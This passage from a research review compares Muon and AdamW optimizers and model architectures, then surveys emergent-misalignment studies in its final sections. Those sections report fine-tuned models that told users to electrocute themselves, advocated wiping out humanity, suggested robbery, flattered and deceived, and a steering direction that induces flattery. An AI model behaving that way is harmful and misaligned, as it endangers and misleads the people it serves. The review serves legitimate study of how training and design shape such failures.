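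On a task where a few facts appeared often and most appeared rarely, models trained with Muon and Adam both learned the common facts well, but the Muon-trained model learned the rare ones better. Wang and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model trained with Muon learns all the facts about equally well, whatever vectors represent them. With Adam, the errors can differ widely between facts, depending on the vectors.

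To find where the benefit arises, the researchers trained models of 160 million parameters with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the rest. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.92 with Adam on all the matrices and 3.57 with Muon on all of them. Muon gave 9% of that improvement when used only for the query and key matrices, which determine where the model attends, and 94% when used only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the model's stored knowledge.

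This experiment compared the optimizers after the same number of steps, and Muon's models had a much lower loss. A model with a lower loss would probably know more rare facts whichever optimizer trained it. The loss gap of 0.36 is also suspiciously large, ten times the 0.036 that Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* for a GPT-2 model of similar size on different text. Adam may have been poorly tuned in the first experiment, and part of the difference in rare facts may have arisen because its models were less well trained.

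### Learning everything at once

Equal updates can also do harm, because they change the order in which a network learns. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied this first in a two-layer linear network, using Muon without momentum. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, taking time proportional to 1/s for a pattern of strength s. This simplified Muon learns all the patterns at the same rate and finishes each in time proportional to √s. For patterns of strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

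Learning strong patterns first is a form of simplicity bias, since the network learns simple solutions before complicated ones. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for cases where losing this bias hurts. In one case, seven input channels each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven output channels each had to produce the vector assigned to the number. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output channels. Networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fit those 14 perfectly. The SGD network also handled the other 35 because it had learned the rule common to all the pairings, but the Muon network did poorly on them.

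A small transformer showed the same weakness when trained with full Muon. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. With SGD, it counted in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it did badly. Its two attention heads had similar roles under Muon, whereas SGD concentrated the computation in one.

In a third experiment, each MNIST image had an extra bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. When the pixel later indicated a different digit from the one shown, the SGD network mostly classified images by the digit shown, and the Muon network mostly by the pixel. With a much brighter pixel, Muon did better than SGD, because the pixel was now the strongest pattern and SGD learned it first, while Muon still learned both together. So whether simplicity bias helps depends on whether the strongest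 pattern in the data is the right one.

These experiments mainly compare Muon with SGD, but labs choose between Muon and AdamW. SGD also beat Adam in the pixel experiment, so some of the harm may not be specific to Muon.

The effect may also be weaker in normal training, where each update uses only a sample of the data. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that sampling noise can restore the missing order. For a single direction, Muon's rule takes the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both produce an update of 1. If each sample adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is often wrong. The average update falls to about 0.08 for the smaller gradient and 0.16 for the larger, so the stronger pattern again grows about twice as fast.

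Their derivation covers linear networks with an idealized kind of noise. In experiments on vision and language models, Muon learned representations with fewer effective directions when batches were smaller, as the theory predicts. But noise doesn't always remove Muon's weakness. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained on small samples in the pixel and channel experiments and still found it. Noise may help less at large laboratories, because it shrinks as batches grow and their batches are very large.

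### Sturdier features and earlier memorization

Other experiments favour Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimizers on two image classifiers, with 11 and 22 million parameters, and two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 354 million. Each optimizer had the same training budget and the same search for good settings. The Muon models handled corrupted images and text better and adapted better to new tasks. Simple classifiers applied to the Muon models' internal vectors also separated the right answer from the wrong ones by a wider margin at nearly every layer.

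The internal vectors of the Muon models spread over more directions than those of the Adam models. Pascanu and colleagues, however, had found that Shampoo produced internal vectors that spread over fewer directions than Adam's. Shampoo differs from Muon and their network was tiny, but the opposite results are a reason not to predict a trained model's properties from its optimizer's family.

Ruan and colleagues compared models after the same amount of training, so the Muon models' lower loss could explain some of the advantage. They also proved that Muon produces a larger margin and uses more directions than Adam at the same training loss, but only for a one-layer classifier trained on artificial data.

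Liu, Wang and Zhang found evidence that is harder to explain as extra progress. They trained language models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its tokens randomly shuffled. Shuffled text has no grammar to learn, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it. The table shows how often each model, given 128 tokens of a sequence, reproduced the next eight exactly.

| | Muon | AdamW | SGD |
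|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.8% | 49.8% | 60.3% |
| Shuffled text | 12.2% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Final training loss | 1.14 | 1.44 | 2.31 |

Muon reproduced more of the shuffled text than AdamW but less of the ordinary text, despite its lower loss. If Muon had only been further along in the same learning process, it should have reproduced more of both. It also started memorizing the shuffled text much earlier in training. Liu, Wang and Zhang suggest that Muon's updates, which change a matrix in all directions at once, make rote learning easy before the model has fully learned the patterns of the language.

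This could matter in fine-tuning, where a model sees few examples and can memorize them. Before fine-tuning, a GPT-2 model trained with Muon had a lower loss on mathematics problems than one trained with AdamW (3.20 against 3.51). After each model was fine-tuned with its own optimizer, the AdamW model had a slightly better balance between learning mathematics and forgetting earlier text. The Muon model stayed clearly ahead on general instructions and slightly ahead on code. Memorizing too early could plausibly explain why Muon lost its lead in mathematics, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment with shuffled text didn't involve fine-tuning.

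### Does it cost anything to switch optimizers?

If Muon and AdamW arrive at different kinds of solution, fine-tuning a model with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining might damage it. Moonshot found early signs of this in its tests with Moonlight, and two papers from May 2026 supported those findings.

Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each on Wikipedia articles with both optimizers. Perplexity fell further when the fine-tuning optimizer matched the pretraining one. The Muon-trained model's perplexity fell to 71.6% of its starting value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam, while the Adam-trained model's fell to 71.0% with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. They also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a Meta model trained with AdamW, on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 61.7% with Adam and 57.4%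 with Muon.

They attribute the loss to damage to what the model already knew. They tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. With LoRA, models trained with the two optimizers scored the same on mathematics, at about 59.6%. In the smaller models, the loss from a mismatch shrank by 39% for the model trained with Muon and 78% for the one trained with Adam.

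Liu, Wang and Zhang fine-tuned GPT-2 models that had been trained with Muon or AdamW, and measured how much the models learned and forgot over a range of learning rates. For both kinds of model, fine-tuning with the original optimizer gave the best balance between learning and forgetting on mathematics, code and general instructions. They explain this by the optimizer's effect on activations, the vectors that pass between layers. AdamW leads to sparser activations, with more entries near zero. A fine-tuning step ΔW disturbs old behaviour in proportion to the average of |ΔW·x|², where x is an activation produced by the old text. The optimizer that shaped the activations tends to make changes that disturb them less.

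In October 2026, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, challenged the idea that switching hurts performance. They pretrained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 24 billion tokens, drawing at random at each step whether to use Muon or AdamW. Seven models had probabilities of using Muon that ranged from 0 to 1. Each model then went through fine-tuning on a broad set of instructions with the same seven mixtures, which gave 49 combinations, with three fine-tuning seeds for each. They split the average score on six benchmarks into

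score = overall average + pretraining effect + fine-tuning effect + interaction

If switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning hurt performance, the effect would appear in the interaction term. For the combinations that used the same mixture in both stages, that term ranged from −0.6 to +0.3 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. Using more Muon in fine-tuning helped regardless of which optimizer was used in pretraining.

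Zhao and colleagues also pretrained two models on eight times as much text, and those results look less clear. The table gives the average scores for the pure optimizers.

| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | 24 billion tokens | 193 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, then AdamW | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| AdamW, then Muon | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Muon, then AdamW | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| Muon, then Muon | 18.8 | 27.6 |

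After pretraining on 24 billion tokens, fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW added 1.4 points to the AdamW-pretrained model's score and 1.8 to the Muon-pretrained model's. After 193 billion tokens, it lowered the AdamW-pretrained model's score by 0.1 points and raised the Muon-pretrained model's by 2.9. At this length, the benefit of Muon in fine-tuning therefore differed by 3 points depending on the pretraining optimizer, while scores varied by less than half a point between fine-tuning seeds. The paper's conclusion that developers can choose the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers separately fits the 24-billion-token results much better than the 193-billion-token results. However, each optimizer had only one pretraining run at each length, so an unusually good or bad run could have produced the difference.

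### The learning rate as a suspect

Zhao and colleagues think that the harm earlier papers attributed to switching optimizers came from poorly chosen learning rates. They continued training their models on the original kind of text. When they used one learning rate for every combination of first and second optimizer, keeping the same optimizer gave a slight advantage, which largely disappeared when they tuned the rate for each combination. The best rate for AdamW was twice as high on the Muon-trained model as on the AdamW-trained one, so using the same rate for both would put at least one at a disadvantage that could be mistaken for an effect of switching. The effect was tiny in any case, well under 0.001 in loss.

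The learning rate can also change conclusions about forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that LoRA forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning when each method is compared only at the rate where it learns best. But when they included all the rates, they found that for every LoRA model, there was an ordinarily fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Lowering the rate greatly reduces forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning, with only a small loss in learning.

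But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because both May papers tried a range of learning rates. Qu and colleagues found that after a switch of optimizer, the best learning rate was lower and the best result was still worse. The kind of fine-tuning data may matter more. Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result on Llama 2-7B, which Qu and colleagues also used, when they trained it on broad instruction data instead of only mathematics problems. Muon scored 52.3% on school mathematics and AdamW 50.4%, and Muon's average over six benchmarks was 3 points higher. A broad mixture may keep more of the model's earlier abilities in use, so that training repairs the damage from a mismatched optimizer.

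All three papers report that matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining optimizer affects forgetting. Zhao and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning raised the loss on the kind of text used in pretraining. For the model pretrained with AdamW, the loss rose by 0.49 with AdamW and 0.73 with Muon. For the model pretrained with Muon, it rose by 0.36 with AdamW and 0.38 with Muon. Muon caused more forgetting in both models, but the gap was much smaller in the model pretrained with Muon. These figures come from a single learning rate, which was half the best one for the Muon-pretrained model, so the objection that Zhao and colleagues raise against earlier work also applies here.

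In reinforcement learning, AdamW and Muon produced similar scores but changed the models' weights in very different ways. After training on mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.8 with AdamW and 78.2 with Muon on a standard test, up from 51.2. Stable rank, which estimates how many directions account for most of a change in the weights, ranged across models from 5 to 19 with AdamW and from 359 to 656 with Muon. How much a model forgot depended more on how far its answers had moved from the original model's than on the optimizer.

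### What differs at equal loss

The results from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough test of whether using Muon has the same effect as training on more data. On general web text, the AdamW-trained models reached losses of 2.943 with 24 billion tokens and 2.801 with 193 billion. The Muon-trained models reached 2.895 and 2.738. The table predicts the Muon-trained models' benchmark scores from their losses, using a straight line fitted to the losses and scores of the two AdamW-trained models.

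| Muon-trained model | Fine-tuned with | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion tokens | AdamW | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| 193 billion tokens | AdamW | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| 24 billion tokens | Muon | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 193 billion tokens | Muon | 24.0 | 27.6 |

Three of the four predictions are within a point. A line through two models gives only rough predictions, especially for the longer runs, where it has to extend beyond both. Still, most of Muon's advantage in benchmark accuracy looks like what AdamW would have gained from training on more text. The exception is the model that used Muon throughout and had the longer pretraining. Its training is also the closest of the four to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's.

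Other differences are harder to explain as an effect of extra data. In small classifiers at equal loss, Muon and Adam reach different margins. Simplified Muon and SGD both fitted the channel task perfectly, but only SGD found the general rule. With shuffled text, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but reproduced less ordinary text. The evidence that optimizers select different solutions is therefore strongest in small or artificial settings, and stronger for memorization and generalization than for benchmark scores. For large language models, the best-supported difference is how much they forget during fine-tuning, though the size of that effect depends on the learning rate.

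These experiments measure accuracy, memorization and forgetting, all of which could influence dispositions. A model that learns rare text more readily might pick up more from a small amount of harmful material, and one that forgets more in fine-tuning might lose some of its earlier training to refuse. Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring dispositions directly when they ran six tests after reinforcement learning, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They reported only the average change across the six, and the differences between optimizers were generally no larger than those between random seeds.

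## Do different designs build the same internal features?

Two networks can get the same test score but work differently inside, so researchers also compare their representations, the vectors they compute between input and answer. If a transformer and a hybrid build the same internal concepts from the same text, that is some reason to expect them to behave alike, though later layers may use those concepts differently.

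### Measuring similarity

Researchers can't compare two networks' vectors number by number, because the 17th number in one has no fixed counterpart in the other, and the vectors may differ in length. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure, compares relations between inputs instead. The researcher runs n inputs through both networks, takes the vectors from one layer of each, and stacks them as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. After subtracting the average from each column,

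CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent method is to list the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each network and take the cosine between the two lists. Rotating one network's vectors, or scaling them all equally, leaves the score unchanged.

A high score means two layers arrange the inputs in a similar way, but later layers may use that arrangement differently. Two networks with identical vectors score 1 even if their final layers apply weights of opposite sign to those vectors and so give opposite answers.

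A low CKA score doesn't imply different behaviour either. Suppose a network turns four inputs into (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second network makes the first number in each pair ten times as large, and its next layer divides that number by ten. The two networks give the same outputs, but their CKA is only 0.71. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed that two-layer linear networks can have the same outputs with different internal representations, or different outputs with similar representations. They also found that networks whose outputs withstand noise in the weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task.

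### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on one shared representation of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. They named the idea after Plato, who held that visible things are shadows of ideal forms. Their main test used 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. More capable language models overlapped more with the vision models.

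Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can also score higher by chance. If two networks represent n inputs with vectors of d independent random numbers, their CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for vectors of length 1,024 and about 0.8 for vectors of length 4,096. Deeper networks have a similar advantage, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

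Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which inputs belong together, rerunning the whole search each time, and counting only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

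*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this puts the boundary between what converges and what doesn't in the wrong place. It compared the networks' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items together. After the same correction, more capable models shared more of these links too, although the links span the whole dataset. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match, and the same happened with neighbours. Networks seem to converge much more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

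The choice of measure can therefore determine the answer before any networks are compared. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis is neither true nor false until its supporters specify which differences between representations they will ignore. Almost any two wide networks will match on a small sample if the measure allows any linear map between the two sets of vectors, but networks of different widths will generally fail to match if it requires equal distances.

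The measured similarity between models also depends on the size of the dataset. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap in nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, two models may have the same nearest neighbour for an item only because nothing closer is available. Pairs of language models, however, still agreed well in the larger collections. Six language models from different families also ranked the similarities between captions within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This supports convergence among text models, but it can't show how much architecture matters because their training text overlaps.

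### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Pythia transformer with 160 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million, both trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Each vector in such a model mixes many features, which are directions that stand for something recognisable, such as a particular suffix or topic. To separate the features, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite each vector of 768 numbers as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 24,576.

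They then ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. These correlations averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different seeds and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. Mamba's 24 layers supply twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12, which slightly inflates the Mamba average, but the similarity is still striking. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth.

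Some of the mechanics differed. Unlike the transformer, Mamba often stores information about a token at the position of the next token, which Wang and colleagues traced to a small layer that mixes neighbouring tokens.

The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8, and also matched less well between seeds. A feature for "the user is wrong but insistent" would be complex, so the high average is weak evidence that two designs would represent it similarly. Models this small also have no assistant-like dispositions to compare.

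### A path from AdamW to Muon

When two models differ only in optimizer, researchers can compare their weights directly. Averaging the weights usually gives a poor model, partly because similar neurons are in different positions in the two models. If researchers first reorder the neurons and attention heads and rotate the vectors to match, they can often find a path between the two sets of weights along which the loss stays low, which is called mode connectivity. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the path exceeds a straight line between the losses at its two ends.

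Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, looked for such paths between GPT-2-style models with 30 to 50 million parameters. For models trained with the same optimizer, a path with one bend had a barrier of at most 0.06 on each of five datasets, while straight paths had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45. On a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the loss started at 3.51, never exceeded 3.55 at the points they show, and ended at 3.48. The barrier was therefore about 0.06, so models trained with different optimizers were barely harder to connect than models trained with the same one.

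In the layer that Zhang and colleagues plotted, the stable rank of the weights, or their effective number of directions, rose from 61 at the AdamW end of the path to 140 at the Muon end. It stayed roughly constant between models trained with the same optimizer. AdamW and Muon seem to settle in different parts of the same low-loss region.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-neuron network in which every path between the two optimizers' solutions reaches a loss of at least one half. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks of the same kind, all perfect solutions are connected, though the regions where the two optimizers tend to end up may not touch.

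On text unlike the training data, the GPT-2-style models partway along the path from AdamW to Muon did better than the average of the two ends. The ordinary loss did not show this change.

### How hybrids divide the work

In a hybrid model, full-attention and linear layers can do different jobs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 by giving them a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asking for one of the values. The full-attention layers looked up the answer, as expected, but the linear layers before them determined which entry to look for. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, the researchers recorded the output of three linear layers during a question about one word and inserted it during a question about another. The model then answered the first question instead 99% of the time.

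Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet for its running memory and Granite uses Mamba-2, but some of these layers do such similar work that they are interchangeable. Removing the relevant block of layers from a 1-billion-parameter Granite cut its accuracy to 1%. Inserting the block from a small Qwen, with only linear maps to translate between the models' vectors, restored accuracy to 92%. One swap between larger models worked only partly, perhaps because Granite divides this work between two blocks.

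Kimi K3 keeps the law firm's rule available to its full-attention layers, but if K3 works like these hybrids, its running-memory layers help determine what attention looks for. A fault in those layers could then make the model miss the rule even though it is stored perfectly. Larger models may be less vulnerable. When Zeng and colleagues disabled the crucial linear layers in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, the next attention layer's focus on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later layers recovered the answer every time.

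Hybrids also differ from ordinary transformers in their massive activations, a few numbers that grow to thousands of times the normal size at particular tokens, often the first. In ordinary transformers, these activations stay large through most of the middle layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that in hybrids they spike just before each full-attention layer. In a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and one full-attention layer in twelve, the activations between spikes averaged 18% of the spikes' height. With one full-attention layer in three, they averaged 78%, closer to the transformer pattern. Twelve released models, including versions of Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, showed the same pattern of spikes. When Su and colleagues trained models that differed only in where the full-attention layer sat,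 the spike moved with it, so the architecture itself produces the pattern.

The spikes affect how well the models perform. Setting the first token's four largest numbers to zero at the input to each attention layer lowered average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4% across six models. In the two models where the team set four random numbers to zero instead, accuracy barely changed.

The spikes seem to help direct attention rather than represent a concept. One layer writes the large value, the token carrying it attracts a large share of attention, and the attention layer then cancels the value. Kimi Linear's base and instruction-tuned versions have spikes in the same places, although instruction tuning is meant to change how a model responds. A large internal difference between designs can therefore have little to do with how the models tend to behave.

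### Same features, different conduct

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar representations also give similar answers. They ran 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems and divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first detect whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers, CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Usama and Chang conclude that models share ways of encoding a problem but not ways of solving it.

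The high CKA scores are hard to interpret because chance can inflate them. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. Some comparisons used only about 200 problems and vectors of well over 1,000 numbers, and unrelated random vectors would score around 0.9 under those conditions. The drop in later layers is harder to dismiss, but those layers also prepare output for different vocabularies, which could lower the score even when two models reach the same decision. The safest conclusion is that a high raw CKA score does not predict agreement.

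*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defends the link between representation and function with a stricter definition of similarity. If two representations preserve the same usable information about the input, they are equally useful for every task that depends on it. But this definition covers only what could be extracted from the representations, not how the model uses them, which is what its dispositions depend on.

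Suppose two assistants both represent the user's displeasure and their own confidence in an answer. The first backs down when displeasure exceeds confidence, and the second backs down when twice the displeasure exceeds confidence. With displeasure at 0.6 and confidence at 0.8, the first keeps its answer and the second gives in. Comparing these two features across the assistants would show a perfect match, even though the assistants behave differently.

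Representational similarity can still be associated with some kinds of behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 276 pairs across eight games. In one game, a model had to guess its partner's secret word from a one-word hint. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs, but more similar pairs also wrote stories and poems that were less original. The association was strongest for similarity in early layers, which suggests that similar models share a sense of what words mean more than a disposition.

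Common training could explain part of this result, since models from the same family were usually more similar. The 276 pairs also include each model paired with itself. Oddly, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest similarity of any pair, 0.106, even though they belong to the same family. The similarity measure, CKA, relies on dot products, which a few massive activations can dominate, so the score may partly reflect those activations rather than shared concepts.

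Changing a model's features and observing what it does gives more direct evidence. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for two models, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They reserved some dictionary entries for each model and shared the rest between them. They then took a direction that makes Llama flatter users, translated it through the shared entries and added it to Qwen's vectors. Qwen began to flatter in a very similar way. Both models can therefore express flattery through corresponding directions, but this doesn't show how readily either model flatters without such an intervention.

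One of the entries reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Strengthening it produced propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced more truthful ones. Llama had an entry for American exceptionalism, which appeared in most but not all training runs of the crosscoder. In a second comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had an entry that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

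Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that most reserved entries did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and that a model without a matching direction may still represent the concept. They don't claim to know where the differences came from. Architecture is an unlikely source of the political ones, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are both transformers with full attention and no experts. Training data and fine-tuning are much more likely to explain the models' different accounts of China and America.

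## Do alignment-relevant traits depend on the design?

To test whether design affects a model's dispositions, researchers would ideally train two designs on the same text, fine-tune both in the same way, and count how often each flatters, deceives or refuses. No laboratory appears to have published such an experiment for the designs DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot introduced. Instead, researchers have fine-tuned finished models from different developers on the same harmful examples and compared how their behaviour changed. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model harmful in general.

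### The same bad data in different models

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity.

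OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and found that it doesn't require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance. Each subject produced more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers to the same questions produced none. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the loss of refusal training can't be the whole explanation.

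Other companies' models react similarly. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, credit Turner and colleagues (2025) with showing that training on bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice causes emergent misalignment across model families and sizes. In their own experiments on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, misalignment spread more readily to the same kind of task on a different topic than to a different task on the same topic. For example, training on bad financial tutoring would typically do more damage to medical tutoring than to summaries of financial texts.

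The strength of the effect varies a good deal between models. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the same insecure code, with nearly identical settings. Before training, each model put stray code into 4 of its 115 answers to questions unrelated to programming. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 did so in 66% of answers, Llama 3.2 in 63%, Ministral 3 in 43% and Gemma 2 in 37%. When Syed generated the answers again, Llama rose to 72% and Qwen fell to 61%, so the order of those two isn't reliable. Stray code isn't harmful in itself, so these figures measure how much the training affected answers on other subjects, not how dangerous the models became.

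Domingues and colleagues measured harm more directly. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 bad datasets, with one recipe throughout, and tested them on 3,202 questions covering eight behaviours. They left out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before training and 75% after, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway from 50% to 100%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

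| Model | All behaviours | Flattery | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

The first seven models are all transformers without experts or a running memory, yet their overall shifts range from 0.079 to 0.565, so differences this large can arise without any of the main Chinese design changes. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the team trained each model only once on each dataset. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may reflect weaker skills rather than worse alignment.

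### Mixture-of-experts models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran the main test on mixture-of-experts models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another model scored each completion for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code, for the five models with a statistically significant gap on at least one seed.

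| Model | Experts | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Yes | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | Yes | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Yes | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were misaligned on both seeds, and both are mixture-of-experts models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss, also a mixture-of-experts model, was among the seven models with no effect, and Llama, a dense model, had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B.

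Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture, because the gap correlated with the number of parameters (r = 0.67). They cite Rim and colleagues' earlier finding that small models with experts are less vulnerable than ordinary ones, but note that the large models with experts in their own test were not protected. However, every open model above 200 billion parameters in their test had experts, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They also count all of a model's parameters, although DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only 37 billion for any one token, about half as many as Llama.

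The two DeepSeek models are a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture and differ in the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. The gap averaged 3.7 points for the assistant and 1.8 for the base model. This difference is nearly three standard errors, based on a standard deviation between runs of about 0.66 points, estimated from the five pairs of seeds in the table. Post-training therefore probably changed the model's susceptibility, even though the design was the same. The length of fine-tuning mattered even more. On the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task after 8 of 40 steps but showed no detectable misalignment.

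Training meant to remove misalignment also has the same effect on DeepSeek-V3.1 as on OpenAI's models. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and then on up to 43,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. The extra training reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but misalignment persisted when the system prompt was about coding. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, though their undisclosed designs may differ from DeepSeek's.

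Experts may still affect where in a network a trait is located. DeepSeek's routing could leave some experts untouched by safety training, and *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports evidence of this. Safety training often steered tokens towards experts that were already safe, without correcting the unsafe ones. When the researchers restored the original routing, the safety gains collapsed. Two models could therefore refuse equally often in ordinary tests, but the one with experts could stop refusing if its routing changed.

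### Hybrids

Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid at the bottom of the first table, barely changed in 13 rounds of bad training. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less effect on this model because of where they applied it. LoRA's small corrections covered the feed-forward parts of all 64 layers, but the attention weights of only the 16 full-attention layers. The token-mixing weights in the other 48 layers stayed the same. If so, the result doesn't show that running memories protect a model.

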